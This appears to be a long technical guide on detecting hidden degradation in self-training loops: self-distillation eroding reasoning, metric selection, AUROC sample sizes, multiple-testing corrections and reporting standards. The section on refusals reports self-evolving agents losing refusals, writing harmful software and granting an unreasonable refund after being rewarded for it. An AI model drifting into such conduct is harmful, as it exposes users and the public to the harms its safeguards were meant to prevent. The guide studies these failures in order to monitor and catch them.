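They trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three loops that used the known solutions to separate right answers from wrong ones. One loop fine-tuned the model on its right answers. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes right answers more likely relative to wrong ones, and the third alternated between the two. Accuracy on GSM8K's own test rose from 61.8% to between 68.9% and 72.8%, depending on the loop.

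The researchers then tested the models on algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection with five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the alternating loop made the models worse at these problems. DPO improved overall accuracy, but it also widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which they measured as

group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

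Group disparity can rise even when accuracy improves at every level. If accuracy goes from 50% to 70% on level 1 and from 10% to 12% on level 5, disparity rises from 0.80 to 0.83. A rise in disparity therefore cannot establish Wu, Li and Liu's conclusion that DPO helped with simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The accuracy at each level is more informative than the ratio.

### Shorter reasoning and unfamiliar mathematics

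A more recent study offers an explanation for such losses. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained models by self-distillation, which uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a solution, and training pulls the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

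Σ_t KL(student's prediction at token t ‖ teacher's prediction at token t),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Seeing the solution changes how a model writes. Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 problems with different amounts of help. They counted ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check":

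| Information given | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers argue that the student learns to imitate confidence based on information it will not have when it works alone. If it stops expressing doubt, it is more likely to continue with a mistaken approach than to go back and try another.

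The model was trained on a varied set of about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on unfamiliar ones. When the teacher was given full solutions, the score fell by roughly 40% on AIME24, the 2024 problems from the AIME competition, and by about 15% on AMC23, an easier set. The AIME24 score started at 54.7%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 40% is a relative fall, to about 33%, or a fall in percentage points, to about 15%. The score on the training problems fell too, so the damage was not hidden.

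Their experiments with Qwen3-8B come closer to showing hidden degradation. When the teacher saw solutions without the reasoning, self-distillation reached about the same training score as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers. But the self-distilled model's AIME24 score fell as training continued, while the GRPO model's stayed roughly level.

Self-distillation on 128 or fewer training problems quickly achieved high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. The model's accuracy on AIME24 and MATH-500 fell more when it trained on fewer problems. A training score can rise through memorisation, so a held-out test from the same source might have revealed some of this loss.

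Self-distillation can also succeed on a narrow task. Kim and colleagues point to earlier results on 2,400 chemistry questions of only six types, where self-distillation gave shorter answers and higher accuracy than GRPO. The test questions were of the same six types as the training questions, so they didn't measure how the model would handle other problems.

Several experiments support the proposed cause. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without seeing a solution. Its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. Every training answer was correct, so a filter that checks only correctness would not have prevented the drop. But the aided answers were also much shorter, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of expressing less doubt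 from the effect of reasoning for fewer steps.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by six of the same researchers, reports a similar experiment. They fine-tuned four models, each on 800 of its own reasoning traces, generated without expressions of uncertainty. AIME24 scores fell in all four, for example from 50.0% to 30.0% for the DeepSeek model. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each drop is a small number of problems. The four models' scores add up to 29 solved problems before training and 15 after.

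The most direct test was to penalise the ten uncertainty words during GRPO training. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing these words contributes to the decline. But a model that avoids "wait" and "check" may also stop checking its work, so the harm might not come from expressing less doubt.

Repeated rounds could make the problem worse. The main experiments kept the teacher fixed at the original model. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, answers shortened further and performance fell more. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then trained the student to be even more confident.

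### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A mathematics test contains no harmful requests, so its score doesn't measure whether a model still refuses them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured such refusals in self-evolving agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks and then change their own weights, memory, tools or procedures based on the results.

Their experiment with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, is the closest to a self-training loop. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downwards in both models, even though the self-generated data contained no explicitly harmful content. The percentages they report for this benchmark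 fit a test of 400 requests, which would give each measurement a standard error of about 2.5 points. A trend over some twenty measurements is harder to attribute to chance than a single before-and-after comparison.

Agents can lose safety behaviour without any change to the model's weights. In two other experiments, Shao and colleagues tested coding agents on requests for harmful software. The counts below assume 160 requests, which matches the reported percentages:

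| What the agent changed | Rounds | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of problem-solving strategies | 3 | 159 (99.4%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Sequence of steps for writing code | 20 | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) |

Both falls are far larger than sampling noise. In the memory experiment, the agent collected strategies while fixing ordinary software bugs, and the researchers then added these strategies to its prompt. Telling the agent to treat them only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. A comparison with an equally long prompt of unrelated text would help show how much of the loss came from the strategies themselves.

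In the other experiment, the final procedure generated three solutions and combined them. The combining step tended to favour detailed solutions, and working harmful software is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless simulation. Nothing in the procedure looked dangerous, and the researchers had chosen it for its performance on ordinary coding problems.

They also followed a customer service agent through 100 interactions. Its behaviour seemed stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses suddenly rose. The logs showed that it had just received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. But each measurement used only ten test requests, as in the refusal test discussed earlier, so its standard error could be as large as 16 percentage points. The logs are therefore better evidence than the measured rise in unsafe responses.

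*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared evolved personal assistants with copies that had not evolved. The assistants used three recent language models and could change their instructions, memory or tools, but not the model's weights. Evolution raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2% over 720 tests. The evolved assistants failed the safety criteria in 316 of these tests, while the unevolved copies failed them in none.

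The zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests. Their search looked for cases where the evolved assistant failed and the other remained safe. A fairer comparison counts every candidate test generated during the search:

| Result over 3,435 candidate tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failures, evolved assistants | 1,105 | 32.2% |
| Safety failures, unevolved assistants | 833 | 24.3% |
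| Only the evolved assistant failed | 514 | 15.0% |
| Only the unevolved assistant failed | 242 | 7.0% |

The difference is now eight points instead of 44. Even eight points may be too large, because the search revised each test to bring out failures in the evolved assistant. Revisions of the same test also resemble each other, so the very small p-values that Das and colleagues report overstate the certainty. Still, individual cases show how a useful change can cause harm. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked, when it should have removed them by default.

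Refusals alone are an incomplete measure of safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which did not involve self-training, found that one agent refused 8.7% of harmful requests, yet harmful attempts succeeded 1.3% of the time. An agent may misunderstand a request or fail to complete it, so developers need to record both refusals and harmful completions. The study also found safety losses both in agents whose scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had risen and in agents whose scores had fallen.

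### When test error is enough

All these tests require time and labelled data, and they may add little to ordinary test error. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and tested them on 172 pairs of in-distribution and shifted datasets. Ordinary test error predicted error under shift better than any other measure available from in-distribution data.

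To find out whether other measures added anything, the researchers fitted a line for each pair:

predicted accuracy under shift = c + b × ID accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues then checked whether calibration, log-loss or error on artificially corrupted images could predict the remaining differences, but none helped much. They also found no pair of datasets where better in-distribution accuracy systematically went with worse accuracy under shift.

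This is a strong objection to replacing a test on shifted data with a measure such as ID calibration, but a much weaker objection to the shifted test itself. The classifiers differed in architecture, training method and amount of data, so their test errors varied widely. When test error stays flat in a self-training loop, the line predicts that performance on shifted data won't change either, so it doesn't explain any change that does occur.

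The study also found that this unexplained part can be large. On some pairs of datasets, classifiers with nearly identical ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracy under shift, which is the underspecification described earlier. The best predictor of accuracy under shift was accuracy on other shifted datasets, which remained useful after the researchers controlled for ID accuracy. None of the classifiers came from a self-training loop, so the study cannot show how often successive rounds differ in this way.

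One self-training experiment supports the objection more directly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for answers that matched the majority of its 32 answers. On a large set of difficult problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, and a validation set made from 1% of the training collection, about 174 problems, was enough to choose a good stopping point.

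Test error detected this failure because it affected almost every input. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement but is nearly always wrong. Any labelled mathematics test would have shown the collapse in accuracy, but the reward would not have, because it rose sharply at the same time.

The same method behaved differently when Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME24 problems themselves. For nearly every problem, the model eventually settled on a single response, but its accuracy stayed high, so the accuracy score did not reveal the loss of variety in its answers. The researchers suggest that training stopped changing the model once all its answers to each problem agreed, before it could collapse further.

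Ordinary measures may also be sufficient in a study of larger-scale training. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained OLMo-2 language models on their own text. Without a carefully designed process for generating the data, this improved neither performance on other tasks nor perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, at any model size. Standard tests would therefore have shown a developer hoping for improvement that the loop had failed. But the scores may have stayed flat rather than worsened, and flat scores do not rule out hidden damage.

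The objection therefore holds best for loops that damage a general ability, such as solving mathematics problems at all. It fails when the training problems are much narrower than the intended use, as in some of the self-distillation experiments, and when the ordinary test omits the behaviour, as with refusals. A developer cannot know in advance which kind of failure a new loop will cause, so if early stopping works in one loop, that is only weak evidence that it will work in another.

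### A loop that improves under shift

Test error can also make a useful loop look harmful. In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find animal sounds in rainforest recordings. They had 24 hours of expert-labelled sound from one site in Indonesia and about 660 hours of unlabelled recordings. In each round, the detector labelled the unlabelled recordings, trained on its confident pseudo-labels and then trained again on the expert labels.

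The results use F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real sounds that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Test recordings | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same site and day as the expert labels | 0.792 | 0.676 | 0.734 |
| A different site | 0.447 | 0.544 | 0.572 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have rejected the loop. But at the different site, recall rose from 32% to 48% over the two rounds, while precision fell only from 76% to 70%. This was probably because the unlabelled recordings included background sounds that were absent from the single labelled day. On recordings of birds in Spain, self-training improved results on both ordinary and shifted data, so better performance under shift did not always mean lower ordinary accuracy.

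The gain in F1 depended on the expert labels. After one round at the different site, F1 was 0.544 with both stages of training but 0.214 with pseudo-labels alone. Mixing the expert labels and pseudo-labels in a single stage gave 0.259.

That last figure makes the mixed method look worse than it was. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using recordings from the original site, and the mixed detector raised far too many false alarms at that cut-off. Its mean average precision, which summarises performance over all cut-offs, was 0.389, compared with 0.386 for the two-stage method. The mixed detector ranked its detections about as well, so a better cut-off might have recovered much of the difference in F1.

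## How to choose the metrics

In the rainforest experiment, F1 differed greatly between two training methods, while mean average precision was almost the same. A developer who picks a metric after seeing the results can often find support for either conclusion, so the developer has to choose it before the first round of self-training.

### Start from the failure

The first step is to name the failure as a user would notice it and the smallest change that would matter. The failure determines which of several similar metrics to use. For an OOD detector with a fixed cut-off, the metric is the share of OOD images caught at that cut-off. AUROC or FPR95 suits a detector whose cut-off the developer refits after every round. The smallest change that would matter determines how large the test set needs to be.

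The metric also has to measure something that test error doesn't. Wenzel and colleagues checked which metrics overlap by using factor analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that explain most of the variation in many measurements. Test error, log-loss, and error on adversarial and artificially corrupted images shared one factor. Results on naturally shifted data also depended on a second factor, while calibration error and differences between groups each had a separate factor.

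A developer who already tracks test error therefore learns more from shifted data, calibration or group differences than from log-loss or corrupted images. Corrupted images can still be worth adding later, since in one of Augustin and Hein's loops they revealed a decline that test error did not show.

These metrics cannot replace one another. Of all the metrics that Wenzel and colleagues measured on ordinary data, calibration was the worst predictor of its own value on shifted data. Its correlation with accuracy under shift was strongly positive for one image dataset and strongly negative for another. A developer should measure calibration on the kind of data for which the system will rely on it.

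### Keep the data and the grader outside the loop

An audit set is evaluation data that the developer never uses to select training data, checkpoints or settings. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined a loop that retrains a model when its data drift, and found that the weakest step was the last one, which decides whether the retrained model qualifies for use. It reports that basing this decision on items held out of the retraining set fixed the loop in one of three drift conditions.

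The grader needs the same separation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop in which a judge selects changes and a separate grader audits the result. If the grader's other errors average out to zero, they prove that on average

measured change = true change + λ × change in the judge's bias,

where λ is the extent to which the grader shares that bias. Suppose accuracy falls by two points, while the judge's bias in the model's favour grows by six. A grader that shares half of this bias would report a gain of one point.

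A judge from another model family may not be independent enough. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which judges from several model families accepted the same wrong answers. Known answers or executable tests are safer where they exist. Other instruments may also lack independence, such as the embedding model behind a diversity score or an OOD detector that learns from its own decisions.

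### Try the metric on models in a known condition

To judge whether a change in a metric indicates degradation, the developer needs to know how much the metric varies without it. A frozen control model shows the variation due to measurement noise. But harmless training can also move the metric, so the developer also needs a baseline from healthy training runs, for example runs on the same inputs with true labels.

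The metric also has to respond to real damage, and in the expected direction. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) deliberately damaged copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training one set of copies repeatedly on the same eight examples raised the loss on held-out text by 75% compared with healthy training. The effective rank of their internal features rose from 175 to 329. Anyone who treated a falling rank as the only sign of damage would have judged these the healthiest models.

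Another measure, the average similarity between token representations, fell under every kind of training that differed from the healthy runs. It fell by 7.8 standard deviations when an excessive learning rate raised the loss by 25%, and by 7.5 when narrower training data raised the loss by only 2%. A metric that responds reliably to damage can therefore still be a poor alarm if it responds almost as strongly to a nearly harmless change.

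To test whether a metric detects a failure in a self-training loop, a developer should deliberately cause damage that resembles that failure. For an OOD metric, the developer could add unfamiliar images with confident labels to the training set. Two checks of confidence metrics require no training. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 should raise calibration drift, and shuffling the confidence values among the answers should lower average precision.

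The next question is how much warning the metric gives:

rounds of warning = round in which test error crosses its threshold − round in which the metric crosses its own.

Wang combined several rank measures into a monitor that flagged changes in either direction. It detected all three kinds of damage in all three seeds, but it responded before the held-out loss in only one of these nine cases, by a single interval of ten training steps. Wang set the monitor's thresholds using two healthy runs, and it still raised false alarms on a healthy run left out of that calibration.

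A metric that detects failure accurately may still not warn of it early. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that alarms for language model failures could have an AUROC near 0.9998 and still seldom warn before the failure began. Du and colleagues claim that calibration fails before accuracy, but they have too few cases to plan around. If test error never rises, the number of rounds of warning is undefined, and the metric is useful because it measures the damage itself.

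### How many inputs an AUROC needs

A metric that passes these checks may still be too noisy to use. For AUROC, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error. With an AUROC of A, n_P positive inputs and n_N negative ones,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_P × n_N).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both rank above a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. For a wide range of score distributions, Q₁ is close to A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is close to 2A²/(1 + A).

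For an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. With 1,000 OOD and 1,000 ID inputs, the standard error is 0.0087. The table shows how likely a one-sided test at the 5% level is to detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.83.

| Inputs of each kind | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, new inputs each round | 0.0126 | 47% |
| 5,000, new inputs each round | 0.0057 | 97% |
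| 1,000, same inputs, correlation 0.5 | 0.0089 | 72% |
| 1,000, same inputs, correlation 0.8 | 0.0057 | 97% |

About 2,400 new inputs each of ID and OOD data would give an 80% chance. Extra ID inputs cannot make up for a shortage of OOD inputs. With 300 OOD inputs, the standard error of one AUROC stays near 0.014 however many ID inputs the developer adds.

The last two rows show the benefit of pairing, which means testing both models on the same inputs. An input that is hard for one model is usually hard for the next, so the two AUROCs rise and fall together from sample to sample. If r is the correlation between them, the variance of their difference is

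SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

At a correlation of 0.8, pairing improves precision about as much as collecting five times the data. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a table for estimating the correlation, assuming normally distributed scores. A paired bootstrap, which Sumit and colleagues used, works without that assumption. The developer repeatedly draws inputs at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on each draw, and measures how much their difference varies across draws.

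Pairing removes only the noise that comes from the choice of inputs. A change of training seed alone could still have caused the same fall, so the developer also needs repeated runs with different seeds.

The metrics differ more in how much compute they need than in how well they detect degradation. Confidence metrics reuse answers the developer already has, OOD detection needs one pass over a fixed set of images, and solve rates need many answers to every problem. A developer can run a compute-heavy metric in only the first and last rounds, but then won't detect degradation until the last round.

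### Ten metrics over five rounds

Tracking more metrics also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests ten independent metrics in each of five rounds at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Real metrics are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but it remains far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The overall chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The price is lower power, shown here for the same two-point fall in AUROC with 5,000 new inputs of each kind:

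| Tests | Level for each test | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% |
| 15 (three metrics, five rounds) | 0.33% | 80% |
| 50 (ten metrics, five rounds) | 0.1% | 67% |

A short list therefore makes each metric on it more sensitive.

Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and detects at least as much. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three limits are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first two results are therefore significant under Holm's correction, but only the first is under Bonferroni's.

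A developer who can wait until the last round can instead test each metric once for a trend, which cuts the number of tests from 50 to ten. For tests on thousands of individual problems, it is more practical to limit the expected share of detections that are false, as Xu and colleagues did, than to try to avoid every false detection.

### When a metric starts to steer the loop

These corrections assume that the test results do not influence the models. That assumption fails if the developer uses a metric to choose a round or change a setting.

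Using a metric to choose which round to keep makes its value for that round too optimistic. If five rounds are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the best measured AUROC is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs of each kind. Selection can also make the metric a worse measure of the property it was meant to represent. A loop that keeps whichever round has the least calibration drift may favor one whose temperature happens to keep drift low, while the ranking of answers gets worse.

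Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a reused holdout set can overestimate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

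The number of tests a developer has to correct for depends on how they use the results. If they run one test in each of five rounds and use the results only to stop at the first alarm, the models are the same as they would have been without the test, so correcting for five tests is enough. If each alarm changes the training settings, the two possible outcomes per round lead to up to 16 possible histories before round 5. Across all five rounds, the developer then has to correct for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 31, possible tests.

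**The reusable holdout.** Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls what a developer learns about a protected holdout set. It works as follows:

1. Compute the metric on an ordinary development set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus random noise, return the development value.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout value with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
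4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

A real decline appears in both the development set and the holdout, so the developer still sees it. In a self-training loop, the development set needs true labels because a model usually agrees with its own pseudo-labels, and comparing that agreement with holdout accuracy could use up the budget within a few rounds.

The published bound guarantees answers within five percentage points with 95% probability, but for 50 questions and a budget of five, it requires about 25 million holdout examples. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof needs, and these still prevented the overfitting.

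*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem for competition leaderboards. Its algorithm releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the parameter-free version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two models' losses on the same items. After k submissions on n items, the worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An attacker can make the error of an ordinary leaderboard grow as √(k/n).

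The Ladder is better suited to choosing a checkpoint than to detecting degradation. If test errors are 5.0%, 4.9%, 4.6% and 5.3% and the margin is 0.3 points, the developer sees 5.0%, 5.0%, 4.6% and 4.6%, and misses the final rise. To monitor for damage, a developer could reverse the rule and release a new score only when the error exceeds the previous worst by the margin. The same guarantee applies, because it holds for any bounded loss.

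Reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real competition submissions, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet and Kaggle competitions also found less overfitting than predicted.

Automated search is riskier because it can try hundreds of candidates. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false promotions, which are accepted changes that bring no real improvement. The system picks the luckiest of several candidates, tests over many rounds, and bases later candidates on earlier results from the same data.

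Their framework, REUSE, tells the search only which candidate it accepted, if any. It then divides an overall error rate α among every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

With α at 5% and one candidate per round, a comparison in round 5 after two promotions has an error allowance of 0.0023%. REUSE uses part of this for a test and the rest for a lower bound on the improvement. If the test gets half, the new system must win at least 72 of 100 tasks on which the two systems differ. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require 59.

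Sun and colleagues tried this on a forest classification task, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran every method with 30 seeds and measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Counts of false promotions are totals over all 30 runs.

| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 test items | Points gained | False promotions, 10,000 test items | Points gained |
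|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate each round | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Elite (population search) | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Separate test at the 5% level | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 items, 19% of the promotions under the first rule were false, but the rule's final system was as good as REUSE's. The false promotions therefore did little harm to the final score here, though they would mislead anyone who took every promotion as a sign of progress.

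Bonferroni also made no false promotions, so the experiment does not show that accounting for every history was necessary. REUSE probably gained more on the small test set because it uses more of its allowed error rate early. In round 1, it allows each candidate an error rate of 0.16%, compared with 0.003% under Bonferroni.

REUSE certifies gains in one score and leaves secondary properties such as safety to future work. For a loop of a few rounds, a simpler method is usually enough. The developer can use one labelled set to guide decisions during the loop and leave a separate audit set unused until the end.

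### A short list for an image classifier

The best-documented failure of classifiers trained on pseudo-labels from an open-world pool is accepting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, so the first metric is the share of OOD images flagged at the cut-off set in round 0, reported with the false alarm rate. Computing AUROC with both the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and one feature distance helps explain any change.

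In Augustin and Hein's standard loop, AUROC fell between rounds 1 and 2, one round before test error began to rise noticeably. Even with only 1,000 new inputs of each kind, the fall would have been nearly five standard errors, enough to remain significant after correcting for 50 tests. But this was a single run, so other loops may not give as much warning.

The second metric is accuracy on images from another source, split into groups that the developer chooses in advance. If accuracy is 80%, detecting a five-point drop within a group takes 800 to 900 new images per round, or fewer with pairing.

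The number of pseudo-labels in each class is a useful third metric because counting them takes almost no extra work. The count cannot prove that the model has degraded, but if it rises suddenly for one class, the developer knows which images to inspect. Negative flips are a weaker choice for classifiers retrained from scratch, since a new seed alone can change many predictions. Log-loss and raw ECE add too little information to justify the extra tests they require.

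### A short list for a language model

Training a language model on its own answers may make its confidence less reliable. Average precision and calibration drift both revealed this damage in Sumit and colleagues' self-training loop, and they are worth including because they use test questions the developer already has. A developer who recalibrates after every round can leave out calibration drift.

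With 600 questions, the standard error of accuracy is as large as the smallest calibration change the study was designed to detect. About 2,400 questions would halve that error. The study created its damaged models by sharpening and shuffling confidences, and no one has yet shown that either metric reliably predicts a later fall in accuracy.

The third metric is the number of problems the self-trained model loses beyond those the frozen control loses. It requires checkable answers and takes by far the most resources to measure, so a developer might measure it only in the first and last rounds.

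The need for two further metrics depends on how the model will be used. If its outputs will train another model, or if a system will choose among many samples, the developer should count different correct answers. If the public will use it, the developer should measure refusals and harmful completions on several hundred requests. The three metrics above would miss a loss of variety in correct answers and a worsening in refusals or harmful completions.

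## How to report the metrics

A well-chosen metric is of little use to readers if the developer does not say how many runs there were or which data guided the loop. Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers give such details in 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own work as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% evaluated the system on tasks that played no part in selecting it. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results, and 11% gave development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether one rises while the other stays flat.

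The true rates are probably lower. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and a human coder independently repeated it for a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader sided with the human in 174 of their 177 disagreements. Among the 22 recursive self-improvement studies in the corrected sample, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection and 14% audited two or more runs. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so it missed most research on pseudo-labels.

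### Matching the evidence to the claim

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which the required evidence depends on the claim. The table gives the main evidence for each of four claims and how many studies reported it. For two of the claims, gains over rounds and better procedures, the count covers only studies that made the claim. The last column adapts each claim to hidden degradation.

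| Claim | Main evidence required | Studies reporting it | Equivalent claim about damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Comparison with the initial system on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 | The final model has lost a property |
| Gains build up over rounds | Audited scores at several rounds | 27 of 45 | Damage grows from round to round |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two audited runs from the same start | 20 of 90 | The loop causes damage in more than one unlucky run |
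| The improvement procedure has got better | Earlier and later procedures applied to the same starting system, with equal budgets | 4 of 26 | Later models are worse teachers |

Under the standard, a developer making any claim should also state how they chose the reported checkpoint, how many candidates and seeds they tried, and whether anyone repaired the system by hand. In one robotics project, people made about two repairs for every skill change that the loop accepted.

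Testing whether a procedure has improved requires applying the old and new versions to the same starting system. MetaRSI, a project in the census, applied its original procedure to one copy of a system and an updated procedure to another. The updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In a self-training loop, a developer could train two copies of the round-0 model on the same inputs, one with pseudo-labels from round 1 and the other with pseudo-labels from round 4. If the copy trained on round-4 labels does worse on the audit set, the later model is a worse teacher than the earlier one.

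Comparing the gains from successive rounds cannot replace this test. Chen and colleagues give an example of two systems that both score zero, where any procedure would add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. A later round could therefore produce a larger gain just because it started from a different system, even if both rounds started from the same test score.

### Apparent gains from selection alone

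The number of candidates matters because selection can produce an apparent gain even when no model has improved. Chen and colleagues prove this for a loop that scores an initial model and 99 proposals and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. All 100 models are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random errors with standard deviation σ.

Any of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th score sets a new record with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes is

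1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final model is the one with the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51σ too high. If σ is one percentage point, the developer would see about four improvements and a total gain of 2.5 points. The expected gain on an independent audit is zero.

Selection can hide damage in the same way. If all 99 proposals were really two points worse than the initial model, the best-scoring one would still appear about half a point better on average.

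Real loops may not behave like this, because errors on a shared development set are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept none of the equally good proposals. A developer can measure the effect by running the loop with shuffled feedback, so that any gain must come from selection. Only 19% of the 90 studies included such a control. The effect occurs in practice. In a project called Athanor, researchers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, and 19 had scored higher the first time than their average in later evaluations.

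### What to put in the report

The core of the report is a table with one row for each round, including round 0 and the frozen control. Test error goes in the first column so readers can see whether other metrics changed while it stayed flat. As the noisy-label studies showed, an OOD result is hard to interpret without the accuracy next to it.

OOD results need separate columns for near and far sets. The developer also has to name the datasets and the OOD score, and explain how they set the cut-off and whether it changes between rounds. Calibration needs two columns, one for the round-0 temperature and one for a refitted temperature. Lost and gained items need separate counts, and the developer has to guard against the seven errors described earlier when measuring them.

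**Intervals over items.** Each change needs an interval that reflects the choice of test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models on the same questions, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between the models' scores. When answers are simply right or wrong, the paired standard error of a change in accuracy depends on the numbers of items lost and gained:

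SE = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of test items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to more than two models, so one test can check whether there are any differences among all the rounds.

These formulas understate the uncertainty if some items are closely related, such as ten photographs of the same road sign. If errors on photographs of one sign have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of a model's accuracy is √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.9, times as large as it would be for unrelated photographs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, allows for this by resampling whole groups of related items. It can also correct for multiple testing across every pair of models.

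*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time.

**Intervals over seeds.** A second interval reflects the randomness of training. With three seeds, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. With five seeds, the multiplier falls to 1.2. Three seeds are therefore the minimum, and are enough to establish only large or very consistent effects.

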